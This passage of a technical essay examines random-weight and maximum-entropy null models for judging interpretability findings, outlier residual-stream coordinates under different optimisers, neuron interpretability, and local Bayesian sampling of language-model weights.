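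Another explanation is that removing the values first lets the other weights adjust, while removing them afterwards does not. In an appendix to the same work, Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random initial weights, then set 80% of the total of the singular values in those layers to zero. Accuracy fell from 46% to chance. After the same treatment, the accuracy of a fully trained network fell only from 53.5% to 50%. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had come to rely on their details. Removal tests therefore measure what a network depends on, which may include random weights.

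### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random weights can also serve as a check on methods that interpret a network's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rebuild each residual-stream vector h from a few directions in a long list. It computes

z = f(Ah + a) and ĥ = Dz + d,

where f sets most entries of z to zero, and training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is called a latent, and each column of D is its direction. Researchers hope that every latent stands for one concept. Since there are too many to inspect, they ask a language model to describe the text on which a latent is active, then test whether the description lets a model recognise which tokens activate it.

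Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their autoencoders had 64 latents for each coordinate of the residual stream, with 32 active at a time, and were trained on 100 million tokens of text. The researchers compared five versions of each model.

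| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Initial | As before training | As before training |
| Re-randomised | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Gaussian |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

Each matrix in the re-randomised versions is drawn from the maximum-entropy distribution with the same mean and variance as the corresponding trained matrix.

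In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model. On several measures of the autoencoder, the re-randomised versions were closer to the trained model than the initial weights were. Heap and colleagues suspect the size of the weights explains this, so the choice of weight scale matters here too.

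The control shows that the high scores depend on each token having a consistent vector. It has trained weights but no consistent token vectors, and the descriptions fail. The random versions do have consistent token vectors, and random layers need not destroy this information. If h is a sparse combination Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, the same sparse combination of new directions. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers can even make their input sparser, but do not establish which effect dominates in transformers.

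Many latents from random models responded to a single token, such as "papers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activity across tokens, which is 0 if the latent responds to one token and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. The entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

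The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and some readers took it as evidence that the method finds nothing real. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters replied that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average score without any learned computation. One quoted a 2023 test in which Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer model with random weights. It yielded many single-token features, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. The commenters' explanation fits the entropy results, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders miss the learned structure of trained models. The evidence points to a problem with the metrics, and the paper's later title reflects this.

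### Randomness in the autoencoder

A latent with a plausible description may not reappear when a second autoencoder is trained on the same vectors from another seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 from different seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Latents that reappeared in at least 95% of runs had higher description scores than those that reappeared in at most 5%, and removing them damaged the rebuilt vectors far more. Description scores therefore give some information about individual latents, even where the average score does not separate trained models from random ones.

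Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the trained transformer unchanged. In their best-known comparison, the restricted autoencoders had a description score of 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones. But the autoencoders that came closest to the normal ones were only loosely restricted. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could still determine up to 36% of its squared length. That leaves plenty of room to learn, since two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02.

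Fixing the directions completely is a stricter test, and normal autoencoders did better than those with fixed directions on some measures. In one design, they reconstructed 85% of the variance, compared with 79% under the loose restriction and 58% with fixed directions. In another, they scored 0.72 to 0.74 on editing facts, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 with fixed directions. But at one setting, fixed random directions detected a concept from a single latent as well as learned directions did (both scored 0.70). With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

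Some benchmarks may be too unreliable for any such comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite, and concluded that two of its metrics should not be used at all.

### Testing explanations statistically

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run many tests without correcting for the number of them. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems and propose a significance test. A researcher computes some score T for the explanation of the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks, and calculates

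p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

One experiment compared probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors, on BERT and on 100 BERTs with random weights. On every layer of BERT, a probe could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the corresponding layer in the random networks. Random layers preserve a good deal of information about which words a review contains, and that may be enough to classify it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

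In a third test, Méloux and colleagues checked whether Pythia-160m encodes the locations of places. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and passing the embeddings through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they add or preserve geographical information that random layers lose.

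The number of random networks limits what the test can detect. With B = 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. The usual Bonferroni correction for testing BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which is possible only with at least 239 random networks.

The choice of baseline also affects how strict the test is. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares a direction fitted to a model's activity with two alternatives. A random direction with the right covariance tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect. Refitting after shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect. The shuffled-label test proved stricter. But shuffling can also be far too lenient. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve differential equations. There, shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time destroys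 their smoothness, so every smooth concept passes easily, even though untrained networks also compute smooth functions.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a low bar. Suppose a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is active. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Both could beat a random baseline, yet each omits half of the mechanism. Forcing A to be active shows that the B-only explanation is incomplete, because the output is then 1 even when B is inactive.

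### Task and training without a task constraint

When a transformer with random weights reproduces a finding, neither the task nor training is needed to explain it. Random weights reproduce both the above-chance accuracy of sentiment probes on BERT and the presence of single-token latents. The conclusion applies only to the statistic being compared, and others, such as token entropy, do differ between trained and random transformers.

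Random-weight baselines contain no task constraint, so when they fail to reproduce a finding, it remains unclear whether the finding is specific to training or follows from solving the task. For example, in the two-context network trained from tiny weights, both the strong correlations between input and output weights and the half share supplied by the neurons active in both contexts would differ from a random baseline. However, the null model with the task constraint also predicts strong correlations at small weight scales, so only the half share is specific to training.

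Similarly, good language models may need the outliers in their query matrices, or the outliers may be a by-product of the optimiser. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of transformers that perform modular addition, the query matrix used only a few directions after training with AdamW, but was almost random in a sampled network that did the task equally well. This is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, though nobody knows whether language models are similar.

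Guess and Check cannot supply the missing constraint for a language model. If each guess at the next token had a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right, guessing just four tokens in a row correctly would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Adding trained networks to the baseline is an improvement that takes less compute. *PhysSAE* combines five untrained networks with networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of this group. This helps exclude structure that training produces regardless of the equation. But a concept that passes could still come from either the equation itself or the way gradient descent happened to solve it.

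## Outlier coordinates in the residual stream of transformers

In trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are usually far larger than the rest, and they are the same coordinates whatever the text. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) recounts that Tim Dettmers found values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. These outliers make models hard to compress. If each number gets only 4 or 8 bits, the available values must span a range that includes the outliers, which leaves little precision for everything else.

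A null model for these outliers can include the task constraint, unlike random-weight baselines. A symmetry of the transformer determines the null model's predictions, so finding them doesn't require sampling weights.

### Rotating the residual stream

Let h be the residual-stream vector, with d coordinates. A layer reads from it by computing W_in h, and after some further computation with result y, it adds W_out y to the stream. Now choose any rotation R, meaning a matrix with RᵀR = I, and make three replacements:

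h → Rh, W_in → W_in Rᵀ, W_out → RW_out.

The layer now reads W_in RᵀRh, which equals W_in h, as before. It adds RW_out y, which is what it added before, rotated by R. If we also rotate the embedding table and the final output matrix to match, the network computes the same function, but its residual stream has different coordinates.

Most transformers also normalise h before each layer reads it. The simplest method, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates. That divisor depends only on the length of h, so the rotation doesn't change it. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Any rotation that keeps that direction fixed is still a symmetry.

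Learned gains are a bigger problem because they multiply each coordinate by its own factor, and doing this before a rotation has a different effect from doing it afterwards. However, multiplying the gains into W_in and then setting them to 1 restores the symmetry without changing the function.

*QuaRot* (2024) shows that the outliers in pretrained language models are not forced structure. It builds a rotation into the weight matrices that spreads each coordinate evenly over many others, which removes the outliers without changing the model's output. With 4,096 coordinates, for example, such a rotation can replace one large value with 4,096 contributions, each a sixty-fourth of its size.

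### A prediction for the null model

The density of the usual Gaussian reference measure depends only on the sum of squared weights, and the task constraint depends only on the function the network computes. Rotating the residual stream preserves both if the normalisation has no per-coordinate gains, so the null model then gives every network the same density as its rotated copies. For a given text and layer, the residual stream vector h is therefore equally likely to point in any direction.

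This holds at every weight scale and for both versions of the task constraint, but it depends on choosing a Gaussian reference measure, as it does in linear networks.

Kurtosis measures how unequal the coordinates are:

K = (1/d) Σ hᵢ⁴ / ((1/d) Σ hᵢ²)².

The kurtosis K of a vector's d coordinates is 1 if they all have the same magnitude and d if only one is nonzero. Some researchers subtract the mean of the coordinates first, which makes little difference here. For random directions, K averages 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.99 for d = 768, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If one coordinate accounts for half of the squared length, K rises to about 193.

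Subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, hardly changes the prediction, because h still points in a random direction in the remaining 767 dimensions. With separate gains, the direction is not guaranteed to be random, and the null model might predict larger values in some coordinates than in others.

The prediction is only about individual coordinates. A task may well require a large vector in some direction, and null networks would have one too, but it would be spread over all the coordinates.

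### Which optimisers respect the symmetry

When the weights rotate, the gradient rotates with them. So if two runs of gradient descent start from rotated copies of the same weights and see the same data, their weights remain rotated copies after every step. Gaussian initialization is equally likely to produce any rotated copy of the same weights, so the trained networks have the same symmetry as the null model. Their kurtosis should therefore also be about 3. Weight decay and momentum, which averages recent gradients, do not change this.

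Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The first step therefore moves every weight by almost the same distance, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1), about 27 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, Adam moves along the gradient. The path of training thus depends on the choice of axes.

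Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices. It factors the averaged gradient as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1, which gives the update UVᵀ (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Delving into Muon and Beyond*). Rotating the stream by a matrix R turns U into RU and the update into RUVᵀ, so Muon respects the rotational symmetry. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) scaled Muon to large language models by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates.

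Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate. If the coordinates are reordered at the start of training, they end up reordered in the same way, as with the numbers in modular addition, so the random seed determines which coordinates become outliers.

The symmetry argument shows that Adam can favour particular coordinates, but it doesn't explain why a few of them become so large. Adam's first step alone would have the opposite effect, because it changes all coordinates by the same amount. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) traces the growth of kurtosis mainly to terms of higher order in the learning rate. This fits the paper's finding that smaller learning rates produce smaller outliers, but there is no full theory yet.

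### Training with and without a preferred basis

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in about 131,000 tokens. The kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3. Rotating the trained weights changed the loss by much less than a different random seed would.

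Elhage and colleagues then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, all layers shared one rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished. Large outliers therefore need many layers that work in the same coordinates. Both models performed as well as the original, so outliers aren't needed for good performance. They suspected that the Adam optimizer caused the outliers, but did not test this by training with a different optimizer.

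*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories developed outliers with Adam but not with SGD. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared five optimisers on a version of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters and a single gain for the whole vector. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam, and rotates the resulting step back.

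| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp rescales each weight's gradient as Adam does but has no momentum, so the results suggest that the rescaling causes the outliers. SGD without momentum is a weak comparison because its perplexity is much worse, and a network that has learned less might have fewer outliers for that reason alone. SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam but needed eight times as much training. OrthoAdam needed no extra training.

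The effect of OrthoAdam persists at a larger scale. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with a change to attention, described below. Kurtosis fell from about 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 at the other tokens, while perplexity changed from 13.4 to 13.3.

He and colleagues used SOAP, which applies Adam in rotated coordinates computed from the gradients. They measure kurtosis differently, averaging each coordinate's squared values over many inputs before comparing coordinates. Under the null model, this kurtosis should be about 1 if the inputs' vectors are unrelated and about 3 if they all point the same way. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. The remaining excess over 3 is unsurprising because standard LayerNorm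 has per-coordinate gains. When they also removed the normalisation layers, kurtosis with SOAP was 1.2. This was the only one of their 15 combinations of architecture and training settings to fall within the predicted range.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of Muon, reported in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using Muon, a single normalisation gain, and an extra learned matrix that spreads out large values from the embeddings. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a model trained with Adam. After compression to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, and an Adam-trained model averaged 26.5.

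Muon alone did not prevent outliers. The code page for *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) lists an excess kurtosis of 361.35 for a model trained with Muon and without Adam, but with ordinary normalisation and no extra matrix. The main comparison therefore shows the combined effect of changing the optimiser, changing the normalisation and adding the matrix.

These results make outlier coordinates a clear case of training-specific structure. They are common in networks trained with Adam but extremely improbable under the null model with a single gain, and networks without them perform equally well.

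Optimisers can also affect properties that rotations leave unchanged. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on three scrambled versions of the MNIST digits, one after another. From the same starting weights, the optimiser Shampoo produced hidden responses with a lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW did, and the network forgot less of the earlier versions. Pascanu and colleagues use this result to illustrate their argument that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the solutions they produce. Rotating the responses does not change their effective rank, so determining which of these ranks is typical would require samples from the null model rather than a symmetry argument.

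### Other proposed causes

Several researchers attributed the outliers to the learned gains in the normalisation layers. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single gain, and the outliers remained. When He and colleagues removed the trainable parameters from the normalisation layers, kurtosis was higher than with any other normalisation they compared. Outliers can therefore arise without separate gains, although adding such gains can be enough to produce them. When Kaul and colleagues gave the OrthoAdam network a gain for each coordinate, its kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381. Adam and the gains both break the rotation symmetry, so removing only one may leave the outliers in place. Muon's poor result with ordinary normalisation fits this explanation.

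Normalisation also contributes to outliers in a way that the symmetry does not explain. He et al. trained a transformer without normalisation layers using AdamW. At 7 billion parameters its kurtosis stayed below 10, while that of a standard transformer exceeded 600 with about the same loss. Normalisation without gains treats all directions alike, so it cannot determine which coordinates become large. It must amplify an asymmetry between coordinates that comes from elsewhere, and He et al. likewise attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation and the optimiser.

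Another possible cause is rank collapse, in which different inputs end up with nearly the same vector deep in the network. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that the average correlation between inputs peaked above 0.8 while kurtosis peaked above 1,000. But if every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.8 and no coordinates were special, kurtosis by the same measure would be only about 2.3. Rank collapse can create a large shared vector, but something else has to align that vector with a few coordinates. He and colleagues note that the link between rank collapse and high kurtosis depends on whether the optimiser rescales each weight separately.

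Rounding errors are a less likely cause of the outliers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small values in separate coordinates could in principle reduce these errors. But forcing the layers to work in unrelated coordinates did not harm performance, which Elhage and colleagues consider moderate evidence against this explanation. In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates where the layers compute and not in the stream itself, which they consider strong evidence against it.

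The evidence on how attention relates to the outliers is harder to interpret. Attention weights must sum to 1, so an attention head must put weight on some token even when none is useful, and that weight usually goes to the first token. Kaul and colleagues changed the formula so that the weights can sum to less than 1. The first token then received the most attention in 2% of cases, down from 53%, but the outliers persisted in models trained with Adam. The researchers concluded that the outliers and the attention to the first token are separate phenomena.

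Their own results complicate this conclusion. With OrthoAdam and a single gain, going back to the ordinary attention formula raised kurtosis from 3.0 to 323. In longer runs, most of the remaining outliers were at the first token. Rotating the stream leaves all attention scores unchanged, so the attention formula cannot favour a coordinate, and some other part of the set-up must do so. That part may be OrthoAdam itself. A rotation that mixed all the entries of a 768 by 3,072 matrix would need a table of over five trillion numbers, so a practical version has to be simpler and may still treat the original coordinates differently from other directions. SGD with momentum should also have given a kurtosis of about 3, but it gave 5.0, which suggests another small source of asymmetry.

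### Neurons inside a layer

The rotation symmetry does not extend to the neurons inside a feedforward layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, two rectified linear neurons with inputs (1, −1) have outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the network computes a different function. The neurons can still be reordered without changing the function, but the architecture makes single neurons different from arbitrary directions before training begins.

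Alignment with individual coordinates in the residual stream would suggest an effect of the optimiser or the gains. But if individual neurons in a trained model have clear meanings, this might be typical of the whole solution set, as it provably is for the largest-margin solutions to modular addition, where each neuron has a single frequency.

Interpretability researchers had largely abandoned neurons for sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these units have one main job and another 7% have two related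 ones. These figures depend on which weak activations are included and on what qualifies as a single job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

The essay also gives evidence that architecture affects how easy neurons are to interpret. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. A null model for the new architecture would have a different solution set, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the optimiser.

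Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. This is compatible with the rotation symmetry, because the output is a direction in the residual stream that rotates with everything that reads it.

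Other studies measured how many neurons a model needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger Gemma 3 models were sparser by the share of neurons needed for each token, which fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but not by the number of neurons, which grew about twentyfold.

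These findings describe trained models, and we cannot infer from symmetry how many of them would also hold for typical solutions. Training the same architecture with Adam, Muon and SGD to equal loss would show whether clear neurons depend on the optimiser. If all three produced them, the task and the nonlinearity would be a plausible explanation. But different algorithms can all find solutions with a property that almost no solution has, as happens in the binary perceptron.

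## Sampling weights around a trained language model

Symmetry alone was enough to predict the size of the residual-stream coordinates in a typical transformer, but it cannot show whether typical language models have clear neurons or the circuits that researchers find in trained models. To find out, one would have to draw networks from the null model, which requires a task constraint for language and a way to sample weights that satisfy it.

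### Average loss as the task constraint

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Pretraining reduces L(w), the average of this loss over a large body of text. The simplest task constraint therefore fixes the average of L(w) over the distribution of weights. If this is the only constraint, the maximum-entropy distribution is the Gibbs distribution, p(w) = q(w) exp(−βL(w))/Z, where q is the reference measure and β is chosen to give the required average.

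If L is the average loss over n tokens, exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that the model with weights w gives to the whole text. With β = n, the Gibbs distribution is therefore the Bayesian posterior over the weights, with q as the prior and the text as the data. Statisticians sample from this posterior to measure how uncertain a network's predictions are, and most of the methods below come from their work.

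### What one number leaves out

Two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. A skill that saves 2 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0002 nats, and a model without it could make up the difference by predicting commas slightly better. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a network can reach a given loss either by memorising or by finding a general solution.

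An average can hide a lot about a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained two versions of a 9-billion-weight reward model and tested them on pairs of answers. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in the Easy pairs and the worse one in the Hard pairs. In the Normal pairs, both answers have the same style.

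| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The averages are almost the same, but the first version relies much more on style. A null model that constrained only the average would allow both versions.

A researcher could add the three accuracies as separate constraints, each with its own multiplier in the exponent. But if they copy the values from the original model, every network in the null model will share that model's bias towards long, formatted answers, and the bias will look like a requirement of the task. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of cases across several open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild preference into a strong one. A null model could help determine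 whether training causes the amplification, but only if its constraints don't already include the amplified bias.

It is safer to constrain abilities that any good model should have, and to set the required performance without looking at the trained model's mistakes. The researcher still has to decide which abilities belong to the task.

### The cost of global sampling

Even with only the loss as a constraint, sampling from the whole Gibbs distribution takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled as carefully as they could for ResNet-20, an image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows its motion across the loss landscape in many small steps. The end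 position becomes the next sample unless a final check rejects it.

Every step requires the gradient over the entire training set, here 40,960 small photographs. Each sample took 70,248 steps, so three independent chains of 290 samples each required about 61 million passes through the data, which the researchers spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. The weight scale also affects the amount of computation, because they made the length of each path proportional to it.

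Language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times. A comparable run on such a model would take tens of millions of times as much computation as its training.

Even this effort may not have been enough for the chains to converge. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the spread within one chain matched the spread across all three. The two nearly matched for 91% of the predicted probabilities and for most individual weights, but for some weights the chains differed widely, so they were sampling from different distributions. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that the chains' accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image differed by up to 8%, well beyond the variation within a chain. These differences are a problem for a null model of internal structure, which depends on sampling the weights correctly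 as well as on getting the predictions right.

On heavily corrupted images, a single network trained with SGD did better than the combined predictions of the sampled networks, so robustness to corruption might be specific to training. However, Izmailov and colleagues considerably improved the sampled networks' robustness by lowering the temperature, which corresponds to raising β and shrinking the weight scale. The finding therefore depends on how strict the null model is.

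Newer samplers need less computation but take shortcuts. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its chains from networks already trained by gradient descent, and large datasets remain difficult for it. A follow-up, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), estimates gradients from small batches of data, which biases the samples, and proposes a correction that reduces the bias. Which network counts as the largest sampled globally since 2021 therefore depends on which shortcuts one accepts. Yang and colleagues used Wang–Landau sampling on networks with up to a million weights, but on spiral-shaped data. Nobody appears to have sampled a full-size language model globally.

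### Sampling near the trained weights

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call global sampling computationally infeasible and sample near the trained weights w* instead. Their distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The second term pulls samples back towards w*, more strongly when γ is larger. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same term in its study of language models.

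This is still a maximum-entropy distribution, but its reference measure is a Gaussian centred on the trained network instead of on zero, so the trained network now defines "no structure". The weight scale becomes 1/√γ and describes how far a weight may move from its trained value.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with noise added. Each step replaces w with

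w − (ε/2)[β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise,

where ε is the step size, the noise is a fresh standard Gaussian for every weight, and a small batch of text supplies an estimate of the gradient. One run needs thousands of steps instead of millions of passes through the data, which makes the method affordable for models with billions of weights.

### The learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is the quantity that researchers most often estimate from such samples. It describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings around w* shrinks as one tolerates less loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings with a loss less than ε above the minimum, where ε is now a loss tolerance. For small ε,

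V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The table gives some small examples.

| Extra loss near the solution | Region with extra loss below ε | λ | Reduction in volume when ε falls 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | Interval of length 2√ε | 1/2 | 10 times |
| w⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 3.2 times |
| u² + v² | Disc of area πε | 1 | 100 times |
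| (u + v)² | Strip of width proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 10 times |

The last case has two weights but the same λ as the first, because increasing u and decreasing v by the same amount doesn't change the loss. A model with d weights would have λ = d/2 if the loss rose quadratically in every direction, but directions that leave the loss unchanged make λ smaller.

Sampling gives λ without measuring any volume. The weight settings with an extra loss close to x have a volume proportional to x^(λ−1), and the Gibbs distribution weights them by exp(−βx). The average extra loss is therefore λ/β, so multiplying the sample average by β gives an estimate of λ. The standard deviation of the loss is √λ/β. When λ is a million, nearly all samples have an extra loss within a few tenths of a percent of the average, so the average and exact versions of the task constraint are nearly equivalent.

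The coefficient also affects which solutions are typical. Integrating over the same weights gives a total probability near a solution with minimum loss L that is roughly proportional to exp(−βL) β^(−λ). *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as determining which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favours. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A but a λ that is 10 higher. Ignoring constant factors, A is more typical for β below about 117,000 and B above it. Near that value, a small change in β switches the null model from one kind of network to the other. If the average-loss constraint falls between the losses of the two kinds, the null model is a mixture of both. This comparison requires knowing both solutions, but sampling around a trained network provides the coefficient of only one.

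### The chance of drawing a trained model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around a network's trained weights. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that a random initialisation has about a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance of landing in that region.

The region contains networks whose predictions stay within 0.01 nats of the trained model's in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions from the trained weights, find how far they can go in each before reaching the limit, and combine the distances into a volume. The simplest version of this estimate is correct on average but almost always far too small, because the region is very long in a few directions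 and thin in most, and random directions rarely point along the long ones. They get larger and more accurate estimates by favouring flatter directions, which they identify from Adam's running averages of squared gradients, but say it is still unclear how far these estimates are from the true value.

The estimate amounts to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits that computers normally use to store one. This may be partly because the probability estimates tend to be too low, which raises the bit count. The reference measure also contributes, because under a Gaussian, a weight that has grown to five times its initial standard deviation adds about 18 bits no matter how loosely the task constrains it. The number therefore also depends on the choice of weight scale.

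Reordering the neurons would add other regions with the same function, but six layers of 1,024 neurons have only about 10^15,800 possible orderings, which hardly changes a number with 360 million zeros. Networks whose predictions are different but equally good could matter much more. The KL limit excludes them because it requires agreement with the trained model rather than good predictions. In effect, it adds every prediction of the trained model as a constraint, including its mistakes.

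Comparing volumes is more informative than looking at a single volume. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally and another to fit the training images but do badly on a separate set. The second network ended in a smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts for networks that generalise badly. For much of training, however, its region was larger than the first network's, until it began to overfit after about 30,000 steps. The volume around Pythia 31M also fell steadily during training.

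Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples from the Gibbs distribution even within one such region. If the loss has nine times as much curvature in one direction as in another, the Gibbs distribution is three times as narrow in the first direction. Gradient flow from random starting points shrinks the spread in each direction exponentially, at a rate set by the curvature, so the ratio between the two spreads soon reaches thousands and keeps growing.

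### Susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues use local samples to find out which parts of a model deal with which kinds of text. They measure a susceptibility, which is the predicted change in some property of the sampled networks when the training data shift slightly. If φ is the property and ΔL is the loss on the added text minus the loss on the original text, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

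The covariance comes from differentiating the average of φ under the Gibbs distribution with respect to the share of added text, then dividing by β. No retraining is necessary, because the covariance can be estimated from the random variation among the samples.

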